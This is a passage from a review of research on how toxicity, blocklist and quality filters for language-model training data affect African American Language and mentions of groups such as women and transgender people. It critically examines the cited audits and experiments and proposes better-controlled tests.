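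The difference also appeared in tweets by people who had told researchers their race, a comparison that doesn't depend on a program's guess about dialect. The classifier was about 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. But the tweets themselves may have differed in how offensive they were, so Sap and colleagues also tested the annotators.

Sap and colleagues showed 1,351 tweets to three groups of annotators. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to think about the author's likely race. When asked whether an AAL tweet could offend anyone, the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, the second 33.1% and the third 30.1%. The tweets were the same, so the drop must come from the added information. Sap and colleagues acknowledge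 that some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as White.

A familiar word can mean something different in AAL. Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Longpre and colleagues used as a filter, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and the AAL equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", at 95%. AAL speakers understand the second sentence as an ordinary statement, but an annotator who doesn't know this usage may take it for an insult or a crude remark.

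Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also found that classifiers trained on five collections of tweets all predicted abuse more often in AAL tweets. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAL as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to those annotators' ratings than to others'.

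The problem extends beyond AAL. The same review cites a comparison of Twitter accounts in which a toxicity classifier rated a significant number of American drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists. Drag queens may use mock insults and reclaimed slurs among friends, which a classifier can score as more toxic than contempt that a white nationalist expresses politely.

Retraining the annotators would fix only toxicity classifiers, whose behaviour biased labels can explain. C4's blocklist doesn't use annotators' labels, but it has a simpler version of the same fault, since it treats a word the same way whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. Quality filters favour text that resembles their reference collection, so their bias comes from the choice of that collection.

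### How much AAL is left, and how much of it is real

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran Dodge and colleagues' dialect classifier over 12 open corpora, sampling the largest ones. The table gives the share of documents for which AAL was the most probable variety. RedPajama is an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, and RedPajama-v2 is a larger collection with little filtering.

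| Corpus | Documents classified as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Most of these corpora differ in their sources as well as their filters, so only two comparisons come close to isolating a filter's effect. C4's blocklist reduced the number of AAL documents by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, which is close to Dodge and colleagues' figure. The educational filter that turned FineWeb into FineWeb-Edu reduced the AAL share about thirtyfold. It therefore reduced the dialect's share far more than C4's list of obscenities did, although it was not designed to remove offensive text. This is understandable, since the filter selects school-level teaching material and people rarely write lessons in AAL.

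All these figures depend on a classifier trained on tweets, and Deas and colleagues checked its labels. Three annotators, all native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics or language technology, read 1,054 texts from C4 that it had classified as AAL. They found features of AAL in fewer than half. The classifier was least reliable at its highest probabilities. The annotators found AAL in 45% of texts to which it gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or of rap artists such as Lil Wayne. The annotators also singled out a text in Hawaiian Creole.

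The check covered only texts with at least a 50% probability of being AAL. By Deas and colleagues' counts, most of the documents they classified as AAL fall below that level and were included because AAL was the most likely of the four varieties. The shares in the table may therefore be several times too high. They could also be too low, if the classifier misses AAL in long documents that are unlike tweets.

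The same uncertainty affects the finding that the blocklist removed 42% of AAL. Some of what it removed must have been song lyrics or keyword spam. But Deas and colleagues' annotators found AAL more often in the removed texts than in those that stayed, so the blocklist did remove genuine AAL. The researchers also used a program that recognises 17 grammatical features of AAL, such as the "be" in "He be driving", which marks a habit. All 17 were rarer after the blocklist was applied. The most common feature beforehand, dropping the verb "to be" as in "He at home", became far less common. A model trained on the remaining text would learn from less AAL, with a different mix of grammatical features.

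Much of the AAL in C4 does not come from everyday speech. About 12% of the documents classified as AAL shared sequences of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, compared with nearly 15% before the blocklist was applied. Annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Most of these looked machine-made, and others came from companies' social media accounts imitating AAL to sell something. Some of the 51% may still be genuine, because annotators in the researchers' earlier work judged about 21% of texts known to be genuine AAL to be unnatural or not written by a person.

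The blocklist also did some of what its designers wanted. The annotators judged more of the texts inappropriate or stereotyped before its use than after. Of the AAL texts that remained in C4, they judged 29% inappropriate for a model to produce and 25% likely to reinforce stereotypes. But the annotators agreed with each other about stereotypes no better than chance, so the 25% figure is weak evidence of what AAL speakers in general would think. Restoring everything the blocklist removed would bring back both genuine AAL and caricatures of it.

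Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, including the educational classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, the quality classifier behind DCLM-Baseline and Dolma's toxicity classifier. They took web pages that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAL and an equal number rated at least 80% likely to be WME. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the WME pages better scores on average.

This result is weaker evidence of bias against a dialect than it seems. In C4, annotators found AAL in fewer than a third of the texts at that level of confidence. If RedPajama-v2, the source of the test pages, is similar, the filters were mostly scoring keyword lists and other junk, which they should reject. The AAL pages were also about a third shorter, and several quality filters give higher scores to long pages. Average scores also don't directly show how many pages would pass a threshold. Two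 of the three exceptions were filters that compare text with Wikipedia. One of these appears to be the classifier used to build RedPajama, and RedPajama has one of the lowest AAL shares in the table.

In a second test, Deas and colleagues used three kinds of text of known origin: transcripts of conversations with AAL speakers, AAL tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts best. The filters therefore do not reject all forms of AAL, and they often score natural speech above the kinds of AAL that are common online. But the web contains few such transcripts. The researchers conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter. If so, a developer who wants a model to learn everyday AAL would have to collect it from speakers, with their consent.

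### Filters and mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier, who surveyed 55 technical reports, also tested how filters treat text about people. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl, found the names of real people and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They divided the people into men and women, and into "Western" and "post-colonial" origins. The post-colonial category included minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people. The table shows the share of these mentions that some of the filters removed. The last column, calculated from the same figures, gives women's share of the mentions that remained. Before filtering, women's share was 21.5%.

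| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality, compared with pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

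The blocklist and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, but they removed so little that women's share hardly changed. The quality filters removed more mentions of men and raised women's share by up to three percentage points. Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering makes women more under-represented therefore holds for the filters that target harmful text, but a pipeline that also includes a quality filter could have the opposite effect. The filters did not consistently remove more mentions of people of post-colonial origin than of Westerners.

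Part of the higher rate comes from removing pornography, as intended. In their breakdown by occupation, the one that the harm filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations before filtering. The test also covers only mentions of people well known enough to appear in Wikidata, so it leaves out most women on the web and anything they write.

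Stranisci and Hardmeier warn that quality filters are no substitute for toxicity filters. In their data, two quality filters raised the proportion of sentences that harm filters had marked as toxic. The filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of the toxic ones, and the filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the toxic ones. As one would expect from this, Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering made models' output more toxic.

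### The claim of "epistemic erasure"

In a newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined four filters and three guardrails, which are programs that check requests to a finished model and its answers. They conclude that all seven flag mentions of marginalised groups too often, and call the result "epistemic erasure". The table shows, for each group, the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each filter flagged. Hatebase is a list of slurs, and HateBERT is a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities.

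| Group mentioned | C4's blocklist | Hatebase | Dolma's toxicity classifier | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 0.1 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 0.1 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 0.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 0.2 |
| Central Americans | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| Western Europeans | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 0.0 |

Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated these rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the filters had already flagged, so the rates do not show that C4's blocklist removes three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. In the earlier test by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the same blocklist removed at most 4.2% of sentences naming people in any group. The 47% rate for men also makes sense only in a heavily selected set.

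In such a set, a filter can appear to discriminate when it does not. Suppose the blocklist flags 100 of 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 100 of 10,000 about cisgender people, and the other filters flag another 30 in the first group and another 106 in the second. The blocklist has then flagged 100 of the 130 flagged sentences about transgender people (77%) and 100 of the 206 about cisgender people (49%). These are almost exactly the published figures, even though the blocklist in this example flags both groups at the same rate. The real blocklist may well flag mentions of transgender people more often, since it contains many sexual terms, but the published comparison can't show how much more often.

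The figures don't quite fit the description of the set either. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the four rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. They add up to 100.9% for transgender people but only 77.3% for cisgender people. The set must have included some unflagged sentences, or the thresholds changed between the two steps.

The filters' results also differ too much to support a claim about all of them. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, while Dolma's classifier and HateBERT flagged the two at nearly the same rate. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central Americans, and HateBERT flagged 0.4%. A rate close to 100% may mean that many of the sentences came from near-identical pages, such as advertisements, and so include far fewer independent cases. The three guardrails' results were more consistent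 than the filters', and all three flagged transgender people, women and Central Americans at higher rates than the comparison groups. But guardrails act on a finished model and remove nothing from its training text.

Stranisci and colleagues also showed two linguistics students 500 of the sentences and asked which they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged, including a sentence on how doctors examine warts and one about a Black woman singing in the 1970s. However, the researchers had deliberately included many cases on which filters and guardrails disagreed. In every such case at least one system is wrong by the students' standard, so the sample contains more errors than a random one would, and 88.5% is not an estimate for filters in general. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.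 A high rate of false positives is still plausible, because Ngo and colleagues' annotators similarly judged that nine in ten of the documents their filter flagged were acceptable.

### Publishing removal rates by group

Several of these researchers want developers to publish such figures. Dodge and colleagues recommend describing the text that a corpus leaves out as well as what it contains, and advise against using blocklists. Stranisci and colleagues propose that anyone who releases a word list also report how often it flags text involving different groups. Dolma's developers did something similar when they tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English, which Stranisci and Hardmeier call a notable exception. In their survey, recent reports tended to be vaguer than older ones. In its report on Gemma, for example, Google says little more than that rules and classifiers removed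 harmful or low-quality content.

A published removal rate should be calculated over all the text by or about a group that reached the filter, not just the text that some filter flagged. Each filter should have its own rate, since a blocklist and a quality classifier can push a group's share in opposite directions. The rates should come with a random sample of the removed text, labelled by people who know the dialect or community. For C4, such a sample could show what shares of the missing 42% were conversation, lyrics and spam.

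It is harder to measure how often filters remove text by a group than text about it. A program can search for the word "transgender", but most pages do not identify their authors. Dodge and colleagues considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to guess authors' identities, so they measured dialect instead. However, Deas and colleagues found that the dialect classifier was wrong about most of the texts they checked. Lucy and colleagues avoided guessing by using "about" pages, but these cover only people who choose to describe themselves. To get reliable figures for AAL, a developer would first need to work with people who speak it to build a better way of recognising it.

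## Tests of how filtered and detoxified models treat dialects and group mentions

A filter may remove much of a group's writing and still leave enough for a model to learn from, so auditing the data can't show whether the finished model serves that group worse. To test this, Welbl and colleagues trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models, one on all of C4 and three on C4 without the documents that Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, with a different threshold for each model.

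### Models trained on filtered text

The toxicity column gives the share of non-toxic prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Loss is the average prediction error per token, in nats, and the last column is accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word test. The bottom row shows a smaller model trained on the whole corpus.

| Training text | Documents kept | Toxic output | Loss, least toxic web text | Loss, most toxic web text | Loss, Wikipedia | LAMBADA |
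|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
| Unfiltered, 417 million parameters | 100% | – | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

The loosest filter cut toxic output by more than a third, while loss on harmless web text rose by only 0.03 nats and LAMBADA accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Tightening the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced toxic output by only three more points and LAMBADA accuracy by nine. The most strictly filtered model did worse on LAMBADA than an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, though it predicted Wikipedia slightly better. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and a strict toxicity filter may remove a lot of fiction.

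People who rated the output agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. Even with the strictest filter, their ratings for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt fell by at most two percentage points.

Korbak and colleagues cite this experiment when they write that filtering out all undesirable content "severely handicaps" a model's capabilities. Welbl and colleagues call the effect on loss "moderate", and the stronger phrase fits only their strictest filter. Perspective's scores estimate the probability that a text is toxic, so a document that scores 0.05 is probably harmless, and only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more. The classifier therefore rated over 99% of the documents that the strictest filter removed as more likely harmless than toxic. Korbak and colleagues' claim does concern removing *all* undesirable content, which would require a very strict threshold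 because a looser one lets some abuse through. But developers rarely filter that strictly. The Apertus developers, for example, discard 5% of documents.

Strict filtering also makes the automatic toxicity score less reliable. Among outputs that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the unfiltered model and 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. One of the researchers read 50 such outputs and judged 32% of them harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. As a model produces less real abuse, the classifier's mistakes make up a larger share of the outputs it flags. A developer who keeps tightening the filter to improve the score may then mostly be discouraging mentions of gay people.

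### Groups and dialects in the same models

Welbl and colleagues tested the models on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about women and men about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. The filters raised the loss for both, but consistently more for women. Among the ethnic groups, the loss rose most for Hispanic Americans, followed by Asian Americans, African Americans and European Americans. The unfiltered model had predicted the sentences about Hispanic Americans best, so the filters did not simply worsen an existing weakness. The researchers published these increases only as charts, without numbers, which makes it hard to judge how much they matter in practice.

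The dialect test used tweets that a classifier had identified as AAL or WME. The unfiltered model was already much worse at predicting AAL than WME, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

Part of this extra loss may come from the tweets' content. Filtering raised the loss far more on text with high toxicity scores, and 27.9% of the AAL tweets scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the WME tweets. Comparing tweets with equal scores would not solve the problem, because the scores are biased against AAL. The researchers would have needed AAL speakers to pick out the harmless tweets.

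AAL speakers also gained something from the filter. Given AAL tweets as prompts, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 72% and the most strictly filtered model for 22%. For WME prompts, the figures were 59% and 14%. Human ratings of 100 continuations per model and dialect showed no clear difference between the dialects before or after filtering, so the remaining gap in the automatic scores may be classifier error.

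Welbl and colleagues warn that a small increase in loss does not prove that a filter is harmless. Suppose a program checks a model's finished texts, rejects nearly all of those on some subject, and lets each one through with probability ε. The probability of such a text falls by a factor of at most 1/ε, so its loss per token rises by at most

−(ln ε)/n,

where n is the number of tokens. If only one in 100 million articles about female actors gets through and each has 1,000 tokens, the loss on those articles rises by no more than 0.018 nats per token. The model would almost never write about female actors, yet the test would hardly register it. A model that learned perfectly from text filtered in this way would behave the same.

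### Detoxifying a finished model

Xu and colleagues looked for the same harms in a model that was already pre-trained. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, using one collection of online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic.

| Method | What the researchers trained on the comments | How it changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adaptive pretraining | GPT-2 itself, on non-toxic comments only | Changes the model's parameters |
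| PPLM | A toxicity classifier | Adjusts the model's activations as it writes |
| GeDi | A second, smaller language model | Adjusts the probability of each token as the main model writes |
| Output filtering | The same classifier as for PPLM | Picks the least toxic of ten continuations |

Only the first method trains GPT-2 on filtered text, and it does so through fine-tuning. The other three act only when the model generates text. Yet a survey, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), cites the work as a finding about "training dataset detoxification", and Korbak and colleagues cite it as evidence that less diverse training data can amplify social biases.

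The test was better than Welbl and colleagues' in one respect, because it used pairs of harmless tweets, with an AAL and a WME version of the same message. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAL versions. Domain-adaptive pretraining, PPLM and GeDi all widened the gap. The ratio rose steadily as the researchers increased GeDi's strength, reaching almost 400 at an extreme setting. They also tested harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied the perplexity of these tweets by 4.3, compared with 2.1 for ordinary WME tweets.

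Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' continuations with GPT-2's own, for 50 prompts in each dialect. They found the detoxified models' continuations less toxic, but less fluent for every method except domain-adaptive pretraining. The ratings were worse for AAL prompts on every measure of quality, especially staying on topic. GeDi produced gibberish when given the AAL version of a story about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. The exact differences are uncertain because there were so few prompts, and Xu and colleagues point out that crowdworkers are often unfamiliar with AAL.

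They blame spurious correlations in the labelled comments, where some harmless features tend to occur with the toxic label. Annotators create this link for AAL by mislabelling harmless comments as toxic. People also direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so a word such as "Muslim" often appears in comments that really are toxic. A model trained to avoid toxic comments can then learn to avoid the dialect and the word too.

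The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. All four methods relied on the same labels, and Xu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with corrected ones. They also did not fine-tune a copy of GPT-2 on all the comments, including the toxic ones. That copy might also have become worse at AAL, because the comments are unlike tweets. Xu and colleagues attribute some of the general rise in perplexity to this difference.

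### Later tests and a missing experiment

Few later experiments have trained matched models with and without a filter and then tested them on a dialect. The closest compared FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu and found that the educational filter raised the loss most on African American tweets, but it measured only how well the models predicted text.

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 language models predict queer slang, using 3,405 harmless sentences collected from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. Each model had about one billion parameters and was trained on a different corpus. Every model did worse on slang from African American and Latine communities than on slang with no specified ethnic origin. Models trained on mixtures with Common Crawl text generally did better than those trained on FineWeb mixtures, but the corpora differ in their sources as well as their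 filters.

Veloso and colleagues also took a model trained on Dolma and compared its prediction error for each slang term with the scores that Dolma's filters gave to sentences containing the term. The model was worse at predicting terms whose sentences had low quality scores, but toxicity scores had no significant relationship with the error. The researchers suspect that quality filters are removing the slang, which would fit the audits, where quality filters removed far more text than toxicity classifiers did. But even if the filters removed no slang, unusual wording might cause both the low quality scores and the poor predictions. Training the same model on unfiltered text would show whether filtering is the cause.

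Other recent work studies related questions but does not test how filtering affects a dialect. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), quality classifiers adapted to many languages did not make models worse at questions about regional and cultural knowledge. A classifier adapted with English data alone did as well as the others for models with one billion parameters but led to a lower score on one cultural test at eight billion, so tests on small models may miss this kind of harm. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) traces the dominance of American English from the training data to the output but does not isolate the effect of filters.

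*Register Always Matters* (2025) trained small models on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, limiting each to one register, or genre, and compared their benchmark scores. A similar design would suit a proper test of how filtering affects dialects. A developer could train one model on unfiltered text and others on text filtered at several thresholds, adding new text to replace what the filter removes so that every model trains on the same number of tokens. In another run, the developer could remove as many AAL documents as the filter did, but at random. This would separate the effect of having less AAL from the effect of losing particular kinds of it, such as angry or informal writing.

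AAL speakers would write the test questions in both varieties. If A is a model's accuracy on the AAL versions and M its accuracy on the WME versions, the filter's additional effect on AAL is

D = (A_filtered − A_unfiltered) − (M_filtered − M_unfiltered).

Suppose filtering lowers accuracy from 60% to 57% in AAL and raises it from 70% to 71% in WME. D is then −4 percentage points. With 1,000 pairs of questions, the standard error of D could be as much as three points, so this result might be due to chance. With 10,000 pairs, it would be under one point. The developer would also need to repeat the training runs and test each model again after identical post-training, since most people use only post-trained models.

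### Understanding a dialect and writing in it

All these prediction tests rest on the assumption that speakers of a dialect want models to be able to produce it. Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, asked university students who regularly use AAL to rate chatbots that wrote in it. The researchers took 100 dialogues with a doctor, teacher or other helper and had three large models rewrite the helper's lines with low, medium or high amounts of AAL.

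The 12 students who judged the written dialogues preferred standard English on every measure, most strongly for trustworthiness and suitability for the role. They rated the versions with the most AAL lowest. Those versions had more than three altered spellings per turn, which Finch and colleagues think came across as exaggerated and offensive. The models were supposed to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but some students said they sounded like a young man.

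The result was different for speech. Eight students rated spoken versions and gave the highest ratings to an African American voice with standard English wording, so they did not object to every sign of African American identity. Both groups were small, came from one university and judged finished dialogues instead of talking to the chatbots, so other AAL speakers may well feel differently. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) includes a survey with three options: the system always uses one variety, the user changes the variety in the settings, or the system matches the user.

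Finch and colleagues changed only the chatbot's lines, so they did not test whether the models correctly interpret what users write in AAL. AAL speakers who prefer answers in WME still need the model to interpret their questions correctly, because otherwise, as Xu and colleagues point out, they have to switch to WME to get good service. A filter that made a model misinterpret these students' questions would harm all of them, even though few might mind one that only made it less likely to write AAL.

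### Possible remedies

Welbl and colleagues suggest that less biased classifiers could avoid the trade-off between reducing toxicity and covering all groups well, but they did not train a model on text filtered by one. A correction for bias may also work on only part of the classifier's scale. Perspective's developers focused their correction on high scores because content moderators usually act at 0.7 or above. The filters in this experiment used thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2.

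Switching to another classifier can reduce one kind of error but increase another. Veloso and colleagues tested four classifiers on 790 sentences containing queer slang, half of them harmful. Dolma's classifier caught the fewest harmful sentences (29%), and a version of HateBERT caught the most (80%). But on the researchers' main collection of harmless sentences, HateBERT wrongly flagged 31%, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8%. The false positives included drag slang such as "throw shade".

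Some direct evidence supports adding text back. Veloso and colleagues trained a finished one-billion-parameter model a little further on about 2,700 of their sentences. Its prediction error on the remaining sentences fell from 1.61 to 1.34 bits per byte, and it became less biased on a separate test of anti-queer stereotypes. They chose the best of five training settings, but all five reduced the error. Training on any short, informal sentences may have produced some of the improvement.

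Who wrote the added text may matter as much as how much of it there is. Among the 25 models, those that predicted the slang better tended to show more anti-queer bias, perhaps because hostile outsiders wrote much of the web text that contains it. The correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance.

Tagging would keep AAL in the training text, so the model could still learn to understand it. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, it usually preserved more capability than filtering. But if the scorer wrongly marks AAL as bad, a model asked for good text will avoid writing it. Someone who wants answers in WME may accept that. Avoiding mentions of groups is worse, because a model that avoids the word "gay" can't properly answer a question about gay men's health. Xu and colleagues expect models trained with tags to show the same biases as the models they tested.

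Developers can also leave the text alone and rely on post-training, as Meta did with *Llama 2*. Meta found that two of the larger base models were more toxic than their predecessors, so this leaves more for post-training to correct. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiments suggest that post-training can correct toxicity well, but the experiments did not test dialects.

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports biases against AAL in reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during post-training. The guardrails that check a finished model's conversations can also flag mentions of some groups more often than others. Among the sentences that Stranisci and colleagues audited, Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, although these sentences were selected largely because some filter had already flagged them.
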